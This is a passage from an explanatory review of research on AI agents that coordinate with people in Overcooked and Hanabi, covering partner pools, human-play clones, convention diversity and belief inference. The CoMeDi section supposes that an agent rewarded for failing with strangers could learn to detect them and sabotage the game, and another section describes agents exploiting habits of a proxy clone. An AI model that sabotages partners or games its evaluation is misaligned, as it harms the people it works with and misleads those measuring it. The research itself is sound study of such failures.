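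Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the new kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than the self-play agent. The simulated person was the same program that had produced the training recordings, and Yang and colleagues ran no experiment with people.

### Partners with their own preferences

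Yu and colleagues used no human recordings and instead assumed that people care about more than the score. Their example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup but a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so self-play agents learn to cook onions. If a person prefers tomatoes, such an agent ruins the soup by adding onions.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains two agents together. One tries to maximise the game's score, while the other has its own hidden reward, which adds or subtracts points for events such as picking up an onion, filling a pot or delivering a soup. For example, a partner rewarded for putting onions in pots and penalised for deliveries will keep the pots full and leave the deliveries to the other agent.

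Yu and colleagues drew the hidden rewards at random, trained 36 of these partners and kept the 18 that behaved most differently from one another. They added 18 partners trained for the ordinary score, then trained the final agent with the whole pool. This agent has a memory, so it can adjust to what its partner has done so far.

The researchers also proved that for every fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a partner to play that way. The method can therefore in principle represent any person who does not adapt, but in practice it covers only preferences about the events on the researchers' list.

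Yu and colleagues tested four agents with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with the agents, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible. One agent came from Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents at various stages of their training, and another came from Maximum Entropy Population, which makes such a pool more varied. The researchers slowed all the agents to about human speed because, in earlier trials, the agents had been so fast that people felt they could contribute little.

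The results depended on the kitchen:

- **Counter Circuit.** The new agent averaged 158 and 155 points in the two starting positions, against 137 and 135 for Maximum Entropy Population, the best of the others. The difference is about one soup per game. The new agent passed onions over the counter more often.
- **Many Orders**, a new kitchen with three pots. It averaged 384 and 381, and none of the others averaged more than 334. The others mostly ignored the middle pot, even when the person was trying to use it.
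- **Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring.** The agents scored about the same, probably because all of them were close to the highest possible score.
- **Distant Tomato.** The new agent averaged 332 and 306, somewhat less than Fictitious Co-Play's 351 and 321, although scores varied so much between games that this difference may be chance.

The result in Distant Tomato is surprising because the new agent had far outscored the other agents there in simulation. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, it scored 278, while no other agent reached 24. With people, it still handled tomatoes better and added the wrong ingredient less often. But the volunteers were trying to score as much as possible, which favours onion soup, and an agent's ability to accommodate a preference raises the score only if people act on that preference.

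The study supports adding biased partners to a pool of artificial ones, at least in two of the five kitchens. It does not show that biased partners are better than human data, because none of the four agents had trained with a clone of human play.

### Many styles from one model

Liang, Chen and colleagues did compare the two in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). Their method, GAMMA, replaces the single clone with a model that can imitate many different players.

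The model's encoder reads a recorded game and sums up how the player acted in 16 numbers. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Training makes the predictions as accurate as possible while keeping the numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a set drawn at random usually describes a plausible player. At the start of each practice game, GAMMA draws a new set of numbers, and the decoder plays the partner in that style until the end. In the ring example, one partner would keep going clockwise and the next anticlockwise.

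The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents. Liang and colleagues had only a few dozen human games per kitchen, but they could generate 100,000 artificial ones. For their Human-Adaptive version, they trained the model on artificial games, adjusted it with the human games, and then drew partners with styles close to the human average.

They tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online. Each game lasted 60 seconds and used either Counter Circuit or Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with both onions and tomatoes. The table gives the average scores of five of the agents. "Clone" is the method of Carroll and colleagues.

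| Training partners | Source of the recordings | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | People | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA | People | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | None | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA | Maximum Entropy Population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, Human-Adaptive | Both | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The Human-Adaptive agent had the highest average score in both kitchens. In Counter Circuit it was clearly better than the clone-trained agent and also beat Maximum Entropy Population (p < .001). In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the clone-trained agent could easily be due to chance (p = .43). Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but its leads calculated from the scores in their table are about 20% and 9%.

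With human recordings alone, the generative model was not reliably better than a clone. It gained six points in one kitchen and lost eight in the other, though the loss was not significant. A few dozen games are probably too few to teach a model the full range of human styles. The artificial games have to be varied as well. One artificial population never learned to use tomatoes, and an agent trained with GAMMA on that population's games did not learn to use them either, scoring only 35 in Multi-strategy Counter.

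The clone-trained agent surprisingly beat all the agents trained directly with artificial populations in that kitchen. This is the best evidence since the original study that even a crude model of people can be useful. But the same method did badly in Counter Circuit, so its value depends heavily on the kitchen.

### Working out a partner's style during play

GAMMA uses its model of styles only in training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that uses such a model both in training and during the game. TALENTS learns the styles from games between artificial agents and sorts them into groups, 11 in one of the kitchens. In training, the agent is told which group its partner comes from and learns a suitable response to each group.

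With a new partner, the agent has to work out the group for itself. It begins by giving all K groups the same weight. After each of the partner's actions, it does the following:

1. It checks how probable each group's model considered the action, and reduces a group's weight more the less probable the action was.
2. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Call the result v for a given group.
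3. It moves every weight part of the way back towards equality, so that the new weight is w = (1 − α)v + α/K.
4. It plays the response it learned for the group with the largest weight.

The third step lets the agent revise its estimate of which group the person belongs to. The study used α = 0.4 and 11 groups, so no weight can fall below 0.4/11, or about 3.6%. If a person who has been fetching onions switches to serving soups, the weight for servers can recover within a few actions. Without this step, that weight might have fallen almost to zero.

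The researchers recruited 119 people and assigned each to one of three kitchens. Everyone played a four-minute game with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the artificial population. The kitchens were more complicated than the originals, with two recipes and time limits on orders, and the researchers slowed the agents to human speed. Team scores differed significantly between agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents.

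TALENTS kept its advantage over GAMMA when playing with people, but the comparison used GAMMA without human data, not the Human-Adaptive version. The test also doesn't show that working out the partner's style helped, since TALENTS was trained differently as well. The researchers tested the third step separately by replacing the partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version without this step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half, but all the partners in that experiment were artificial.

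With artificial partners, TALENTS also did worse in Forced Coordination than the agent trained directly with the population. The researchers think it spent too much of its training with partners who could not do their share. In that kitchen, a team with such a partner serves hardly any soup.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that prediction during play can help people. Its full agent predicts what the person will do and uses that prediction to choose its actions. In all five standard kitchens, this agent had a higher average score with people than versions that relied less on prediction, and most of the differences were significant.

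### Proxy scores and the value of human data

Liang and colleagues found that testing with a human proxy can give the wrong idea of which agent is better. In Counter Circuit, the Human-Adaptive agent's final score with the proxy was no better than the clone-trained agent's. With people, it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. The proxy was a clone too, and an agent trained with one clone can exploit habits that another clone shares but people don't. The same bias probably inflated the human-aware agent's lead in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, which is another reason to rely on their user study.

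The evidence for Optimal Behavior Prior still comes from simulated people. The same is true of a newer method in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which gives artificial training partners human-like limits. The researchers checked that these partners behave somewhat like real players, but they have not yet completed their study with people.

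It is also unclear how much human recordings add once an agent has varied artificial partners. In the closest comparison, between the last two rows of the table, human data raised GAMMA's average by ten points in Counter Circuit and five in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues do not report a significance test for either, and the five-point difference is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. The Human-Adaptive version also changed two things at once, adjusting the model and choosing which styles to draw.

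More recent work has mostly looked for improvements elsewhere. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) paired 73 people with six agents, none of which had been trained on human play. The best agent was trained with many artificial partners in many kitchens.

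## Overcooked experiments: agents trained on varied partners and kitchens

Recording people takes time, and a model trained on only a few games often imitates them badly. Strouse, McKee and colleagues avoided recordings in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) by training an agent with a large pool of artificial partners instead of a model of a person. Later researchers regularly compare their own agents with this method, called Fictitious Co-Play.

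### Practising with a pool of partners

Fictitious Co-Play has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting network. Save three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned about half its final score, and one from the end.
2. Keep all 96 copies fixed and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from the pool.

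Separate training runs settle on different conventions, such as which side to take when two cooks meet in a corridor, so the new agent has to learn to work with all of them. The unfinished copies stand in for people who are still learning the game. Ordinary training produces these copies along the way, so they require no extra training. Since the partners never learn, the new agent cannot rely on them to adjust to it. The agent has a memory, so it can change what it does after watching a partner for a while.

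Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with a human proxy, a mixed group of new self-play agents, and untrained agents that act more or less at random. They also trained versions with different partner pools, in some of which the partners' networks varied in size and in whether they had a memory. The table gives the average number of soups per game across the five standard kitchens.

| Training pool | With the human proxy | With mixed self-play agents | With untrained agents |
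|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies of each partner | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished copies only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three copies, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving the unfinished copies out of the pool more than halved the score with the proxy. Varying the networks recovered part of that loss, but it did not raise the score when the unfinished copies were included. Training with more partners helped up to a point. With the proxy, the agent served 8.4 soups after training with 4 self-play partners, 10.6 after 32, and 10.8 after 128.

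### The comparison with cloned humans

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from all the training methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone (p < .001 for each comparison). The clone-trained agent also outperformed the self-play agent, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. When participants compared their last two partners, they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

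The agents' habits help explain the scores. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, with the agent choosing its preferred pot about 55% of the time. The other agents strongly preferred one pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it spent less time blocked by its partner.

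However, the clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as the 15 to 17 that Carroll and colleagues had in most kitchens, and divided them between the practice clone and the proxy. Strouse and colleagues report 12,000 time steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 for Carroll and colleagues, but five games of 1,200 steps contain only 6,000 unless each player's steps are counted separately.

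They noticed no difference in how well their clones performed, so the shortage may not have mattered much. But a clone can score well and still imitate only a narrow range of players, as Yu and colleagues found with the original clones. The experiment also compared an agent trained with a single clone to one trained with 96 artificial partners, so the agents differed in the variety of their training partners as well as in whether those partners were based on human play.

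The study therefore shows that an agent can play well with people without a model of them, but a good model might still help.

### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar conventions

Fictitious Co-Play makes it more plausible that a clone helps only by leading the agent into more situations, an explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. An untrained network that wanders around the kitchen is a terrible model of a person, yet adding untrained and half-trained partners greatly improved the agent's scores with people. But a varied pool also exposes the agent to new conventions, so this result does not show whether the situations or the conventions matter.

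Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb, so he can identify the animal without any agreement with Alice.

Even so, agents trained in ten self-play pairs did well with their own partners and badly with partners from other pairs. Each Bob had learned to read only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who had practised with an Alice pressing buttons at random guessed correctly with all the Alices. The other Bobs failed because they lacked practice with the remaining bulbs, although the failures looked like a clash of conventions.

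To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play from unusual starting positions. They had the second group's agents play one another, saved every tenth state, and started practice games from saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. The starting positions made these agents familiar with situations that a game with a stranger could lead to, but the agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on a convention with the stranger.

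In the table, the gap is the difference between an agent's self-play score and its cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
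| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked mostly because they meet unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. The evidence is very good in Forced Coordination, where varied starts almost closed the gap between self-play scores and scores with new partners, but weaker in Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. This is partly because varied starts also raised the self-play score there, from 214 to 269. But cooks can go round the ring in either direction, so clashing conventions may explain some of the remaining gap.

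The experiment's setup also favoured the explanation. The saved states came from games between the same agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent had practised in the situations its partners would create. Nobody can collect such states in advance for a person the agent has never met.

Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware one. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress, for example by standing in corners or repeatedly picking up an onion and putting it down. If the human-aware agent was among those that got stuck, training with a clone had not prepared it for even this harmless clutter.

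### Partners with incompatible conventions

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) used a method called CoMeDi to train artificial partners with different conventions, one after another. Each new partner learns to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it is most compatible with. Partners that differ only in the routes they walk can still cook together, so the method does not treat them as different.

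An agent rewarded for failing with strangers may learn to identify them and sabotage the game. For example, it might start by putting a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself would pick it up but a stranger would not. If its partner leaves the plate there, the agent could then stop working. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added practice games that begin with a mixture of moves from copies and strangers, then switch at a random moment to ordinary play between copies. An agent that sabotages the first part loses points in the second.

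Finally, they trained one agent to handle all the conventions in the pool and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. An agent trained by the same method without the extra practice games scored 2.48.

Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of their eight conventions best fitted the situations in these games. For 20 of the 25 people, the most common was the first, which ordinary self-play had found. This suggests that a clash of conventions was not the main reason for the self-play agent's low score. But the estimates come from games with the CoMeDi agent, and people may have adopted that convention because their partner did. No participant followed a single convention throughout, so an agent would still have needed to cope with departures from it.

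### A version of the game with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with a restricted view and hidden recipes, so that practice in more situations would not be enough. The game chooses a recipe at random and shows it on a display that only a nearby player can see. It can also randomise where the players start.

They built three types of kitchen around the problem of passing on the recipe:

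- **A button.** The player who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other player, at a small cost. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which strangers do not understand.
- **Feedback only.** There is no button, but both players find out whether a delivery was correct. Two strangers could use this to work out a code as they play.
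- **Demonstration.** The players get neither a button nor feedback. A player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients their partner puts in the pot.

In the simpler button kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with strangers. Scores can be negative because the game can deduct points for wrong deliveries. Training from varied starting positions raised the score with strangers only to −17. It helped more in the simpler demonstration kitchen, raising that score from 36 to 112, but these agents still did better with copies of themselves, scoring 170. Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers in the button and feedback kitchens, but never averaged more than 46. Its pool of training partners was fairly small, and a larger one might have done better.

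These experiments involved no people, but they show that a high score in the original game is weak evidence that an agent can infer something its partner knows, because an agent can do well in the original kitchens if it keeps playing sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

### Practising in many kitchens

If unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, varying the kitchen may help as much as varying the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tests this with Cross-Environment Cooperation, a method that trains an agent only with copies of itself but in a huge variety of kitchens.

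The researchers first tried the idea in a simple grid game. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on different green squares. In ordinary self-play, one player may learn always to go up and the other always to go down, so players from separate training runs may head for the same square. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails if the squares move. The researchers therefore changed the positions of the squares and players in every training game. The resulting agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an unfamiliar layout, where perfect play would have scored 0.955.

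For Overcooked, a program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, rotates them and places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random. It checks that the players can make soup, and can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> different kitchens. An agent in a new kitchen cannot rely on a memorised route, and the researchers argue that it learns general habits of cooperation instead. In their study with people, the agent scored higher than agents trained with populations of partners, and participants rated it above all other agents.

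Later results were less favourable to Cross-Environment Cooperation. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it scored lower than Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play in three of four kitchens. In Counter Circuit, Cross-Environment Cooperation averaged 52 and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 107.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained in varied kitchens still developed different habits in separate training runs, so this training might not be enough to prepare them for new partners. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot in Counter Circuit, some agents preferred to move left, while others preferred to turn to the pot. In another game, where two players had to meet at the same goal, such agents coped with new goal positions but did considerably worse with new partners.

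### Combining partners and kitchens

Zhang and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first trained six agents in self-play, each in many generated kitchens, and used an early, a middle and a late copy of each as partners. They then trained a new agent with these fixed partners, again in many kitchens. Neither stage included the five standard kitchens.

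An earlier attempt to combine the two, by the developers of Cross-Environment Cooperation, had not worked well. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their agent a second task: at every time step, it also has to predict the next state of the game. Let z be the agent's memory of the game so far, a the action it is about to take, and s′ the state that actually follows. The prediction loss is

L = −log p(s′ | z, a),

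where p is the probability that the agent's network gave to s′. If that probability was 0.8, the loss is about 0.22, and if it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training maximises the game score minus a fixed multiple of this loss. The agent knows its own action and can learn the rules of the kitchen, so most of what remains to be predicted is the partner's move.

The researchers assigned each of their 73 participants to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each participant played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. Five of the agents were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which rewards an agent during training for identifying its partner.

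The new agent scored significantly higher on average than each of the others. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and felt it got in their way less. Four of its competitors had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in, while the new agent had never practised there. But the study covered only two kitchens, and one short game per agent is little evidence of how a pair would get on over time.

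The new method's agent did better with people than CoMeDi's, although it trained with a less varied pool of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situations, and the new method's pool scored 0.30 to CoMeDi's 0.43. Partner variety alone therefore does not explain the result. The new method's agent had also practised in far more kitchens, and with the prediction task.

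Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, which supports the claim that prediction helps an agent play with unfamiliar agents. The researchers did not test this reduced version with people, so it is unknown how much prediction contributed to the scores with people.

### Partner models that nobody designed

The predictor in Cross-Environment Co-Play fits Albrecht and Stone's definition of a partner model because it must predict the partner's next position from the game so far. Zhang and colleagues compared the partner's predicted position with its current one to determine which move the agent predicted. The agent predicted people's moves better than chance, although it had never trained on human play.

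Its memory also contained information about its partner's skill, which nobody had trained it to estimate. A simple classifier could use the memory to tell whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late copy, and became more accurate as the game went on. The classifier could not do this with the memory of an agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with people, the participants it classed as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose.

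An agent may hold such information without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for differences in behaviour. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent held an onion while one pot contained two onions and a nearer pot contained one. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to help fill the pots. With a less skilled partner, it tended to add the third onion to the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. The kitchen looked the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the agent remembered.

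The agent may have remembered something simpler than skill, such as how often the partner had stood still. Researchers could test this by altering the relevant part of the agent's memory and checking whether its choice of pot changes.

Mon-Williams and colleagues found similar signs of partner modelling in agents that had no prediction task. In one experiment, they replaced the partner halfway through the game with one whose strengths were reversed. The agent, which could choose its partner's job, gave the new partner a different one, and the rate of soup production recovered.

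In another experiment, the agents could perceive only their own square and what they were holding, so they had to judge their partner's competence from its effects. Agents trained with varied partners still served 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with just one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. All the partners in these experiments were artificial.

Some of these agents therefore arguably have an implicit partner model, but it covers movements and ability, which is much less than theory of mind. Zhang and colleagues say that the agent's memory reflects broad skill rather than a particular partner's detailed intentions. Ordinary Overcooked also gives an agent little reason to keep track of what its partner knows, because nothing is hidden.

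### Blocked states

Kang and colleagues produce varied partners without changing the kitchen. Their method selects a state of the game and trains partners that lose points for coming close to it, so these partners have to find another way to cook. The method gradually learns not to select essential states, such as picking up a dish, because a partner that avoids them is useless. The main agent practises half the time with copies of itself and half with the restricted partners. It also learns to predict its partner's actions.

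In ablations on Counter Circuit, the full method averaged 168 in cross-play. The average fell to 38 without the restricted partners and to 142 without action prediction. The second drop was smaller than the typical variation around either average, so prediction seems to matter much less here than varied practice.

In a study with 40 people, the agent had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions with its partner per delivery. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment but used the official versions of its competitors, which may have enlarged its lead. As in the study of Cross-Environment Co-Play, none of the competitors had trained on human recordings. Both studies therefore add to the evidence that agents can do well without human data, but neither tested whether such data would have improved them.

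### Learning from earlier games

Most of these agents start each game with an empty memory. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its agent a record of its last five games with the same partner. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It adapts by taking these games as input, without any change to its network.

CooT's training partners had hidden preferences, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The researchers trained a best response to each of 36 such partners and recorded the games. CooT then learned to predict, from several games with a partner, what the best response to that partner would do next. With new artificial partners, its scores rose over roughly the first 15 games. After a sudden switch to a partner with different preferences, CooT recovered within six games. It played worse when given more than five past games, probably because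 the oldest ones no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

Wang and colleagues tested CooT with 36 people in Coordination Ring. Each person played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points per round, and the Maximum Entropy Population agent came second with 53.0. Half the participants chose CooT as their best partner. Eight rounds also give a person time to learn an agent's habits, so the averages do not separate the effect of CooT adapting to people from that of people adapting to CooT.

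## How Hanabi agents reason about a partner's beliefs

Hanabi agents differ mainly in how much they infer about their own hidden cards from their partner's moves.

### The literal belief

A player can learn a lot from the content of the hints and the cards on view, without asking why the partner gave a hint. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) describes agents that keep a table for each hidden card, with a cell for every combination of colour and rank. Each cell starts with the number of copies in the deck, for example 3 for the red 1 and 1 for the red 5. The agent sets a cell to zero if a hint rules out that combination, and subtracts one whenever it sees a copy somewhere else.

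Fukushima and colleagues give an example. Hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The partner's hand and the discard pile contain one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. After subtracting these and the cards on the stacks, the player has not seen the following copies:

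| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. Three of them are playable (the red 2 and both blue 4s), so the chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%.

This assumes that the player knows nothing about the other cards in their hand. If earlier hints had identified one of them as a red 2, that card would be the last unseen copy. Seven possibilities would then remain, two of them playable, and the chance of failure would rise to 5/7, or about 71%. Fukushima and colleagues therefore count the possible combinations for the whole hand instead of treating each card separately.

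The literal belief is correct if the partner's choice of hint conveys nothing beyond the hint's content. This would be true if, for example, the partner picked one of the player's cards at random and tossed a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank, but people don't choose hints that way.

### Asking why the partner gave a hint

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change once the player takes the partner's reasons into account. Let x be a hand the player might hold and h the hint they received. Then

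P(x | h) = P(h | x) P(x) / Σ P(h | x′) P(x′),

where the sum runs over all possible hands x′. P(x) is the player's belief before the hint, and P(h | x) is the probability that a partner looking at hand x would give that hint.

In the example, suppose the partner was six times as likely to give the last hint if the card was playable as if it was not. The odds that the card is playable then rise from 3:5 to 18:5, and the chance of failure falls from 62.5% to 5/23, or about 22%. If the partner was equally likely to give the hint either way, the chance of failure stays at 62.5%.

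The factor of six is an assumption about the partner. If the partner actually ignores whether cards are playable, the player will take a 62.5% risk while believing it is 22%. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that to learn about the world from someone's action, an observer has to understand why they took it.

Experienced players take this kind of reasoning further with a tactic that Bard and colleagues describe, called the finesse, which needs at least three players. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. Carol will probably assume it is the white 2, which is playable, but it is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1 yet. Bob plays before Carol and can see the mistake she is about to make. He can think of only one good reason for Alice's hint, which is that he holds the red 1, probably as his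 newest card. He plays it, which makes Carol's red 2 playable. Alice gets two cards played with one hint, but only because Bob works out what she expected Carol to believe and what she expected him to conclude from that.

### Outer, Intentional and Full

Eger and colleagues compared three rule-based agents that share the same outline. On its turn, each agent does the first of these that it can:

1. Play a card that it knows is playable.
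2. Discard a card that it knows is useless.
3. Give a hint.
4. Discard some other card.

**Outer**, which follows an earlier program by Osawa, gives hints that add to the partner's knowledge, even if the partner can't use them yet, and sometimes resorts to random hints.

**Intentional** chooses a hint by what it wants the person to do:

1. It decides what should happen to each of the person's cards. They should play it, discard it or keep it, or they may discard it because another copy remains.
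2. For each possible hint, it updates its table of what the person knows and predicts their response. It expects the person to play a card that the hint points to if the card might be playable. Otherwise, it expects them to discard the card if that might be safe, and to keep it if not.
3. It rejects any hint that it expects to make the person play the wrong card, or discard a card they should play or keep.
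4. It scores the remaining hints, with 3 points for each card the person should play, 2 for each useless card they would discard and 1 for each card with a spare copy. It gives the hint with the highest total, provided that this is above zero.

Suppose a person has four red cards and none of them is playable. Pointing them all out conveys a lot of information, but the person may well conclude that one of them is playable, so Intentional rejects the hint. Eger and colleagues based the prediction rule on the philosopher H. P. Grice's observation that people expect remarks to be relevant and unambiguous.

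Intentional plays only cards it knows are playable. **Full** also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives. If a hint points to a card that might be playable, Full plays it, choosing the leftmost if there are several. It doesn't consider how likely the card is to be playable, so it treats a chance of 1 in 8 the same as 7 in 8.

Another program by Osawa comes closer to Bayes' rule. It goes through every hand it might hold and rules out those for which it would have given a different hint in its partner's place. This amounts to setting P(h | x) to 1 or 0. Eger and colleagues considered this too slow for real-time play with people.

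In simulations of 10,000 games per pairing, two Full agents averaged 17.1 points under partial scoring, while two Intentional agents averaged 12.6. Each Intentional agent gave hints that it expected its partner to act on, but neither acted on the hints it received. Full and Outer averaged 6.9, the lowest of any pairing, partly because Full treated Outer's random hints as instructions. An agent that looks for intentions can therefore do worse than one that takes hints literally if its partner hints at random.

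*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, an agent that combines hand-picked considerations with learned weights. Cyclone assumes that a person's probability of playing a card equals the literal chance that the card is playable (3/8 in the earlier example). But it gives extra weight to a card when a hint gives new information about that card alone, because people usually single out playable cards. It therefore infers more from hints than it expects its partner to. Kantack first fitted the weights to 376 of the author's own decisions, matching 64% of them, and then adjusted the weights so that Cyclone would score well with the resulting clone.

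### Codes learned in self-play

Self-play agents can learn what hints mean without rules from their designers. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) achieved this by calculating beliefs explicitly in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

In principle, each player has to consider what the other believes, what the other believes about their own beliefs, and so on. The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids this with a public belief, a probability distribution over both hands that uses only information available to both players. Each player can compute it and get the same answer. A turn then works as follows:

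1. From the public belief, a shared network chooses a plan that specifies a move for every hand the acting player might see in front of them. One such plan might be "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard".
2. The acting player looks at their partner's actual hand and makes the move that the plan specifies.
3. Both players rule out all the hands for which the plan specified a different move.

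The third step again applies Bayes' rule with P(h | x) equal to 1 or 0, but here the assumption about the partner is always correct because both players know the plan. The network chooses plans partly at random during training, so the agents share a random seed before the game to get the same plan. An exact calculation is impractical because there are about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible pairs of hands at the start of a game. The agents therefore keep a separate distribution for each card and estimate the updates from a sample of hands.

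The agents averaged 24.17 points together under partial scoring. They drew inferences from each other's choices, which reduced their uncertainty about the hidden cards by about 40% compared with literal information alone. When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card on its next turn more than 80% of the time. The agents sometimes sent a message by trying to play a card that did not fit.

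Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder uses a network with memory that learns what a partner's moves imply, without calculating beliefs explicitly. During training, agents must sometimes make random moves to discover better ones, but these moves carry no information about the cards, which makes a partner's moves harder to interpret. Suppose a partner makes a random move half the time and otherwise gives a particular hint if and only if a card is playable. With 20 possible moves, the probability of the hint is 0.525 if the card is playable and 0.025 if it is not. If the card had a 3/8 chance of being playable before the hint, the player can be only 93% sure afterwards, whereas without the random moves the player would be certain.

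Hu and Foerster's solution is to show the partner, during training, both the move the agent made and the move it considered best. The partner can then learn what the agent's deliberate choices mean. After training, the agents stop making random moves, so the move an agent makes is always the one it considers best.

These methods give a pair of agents a very efficient code, but nothing makes it intelligible to anyone else. The hint "red" could just as well have meant "discard your oldest card". For Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents separately with the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". A person playing with one of these agents would have the same problem, and would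 also have to discover that the hint was a code.

### Other-Play

Other-Play prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Exchanging the colours throughout a game of Hanabi changes nothing important, so there are 120 equivalent ways to label the five colours. Let φ be one of these relabellings, π₁ and π₂ the policies of the two players, and J their average score. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

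E<sub>φ</sub>[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

the average score when the second player follows an equivalent policy with the colours exchanged at random.

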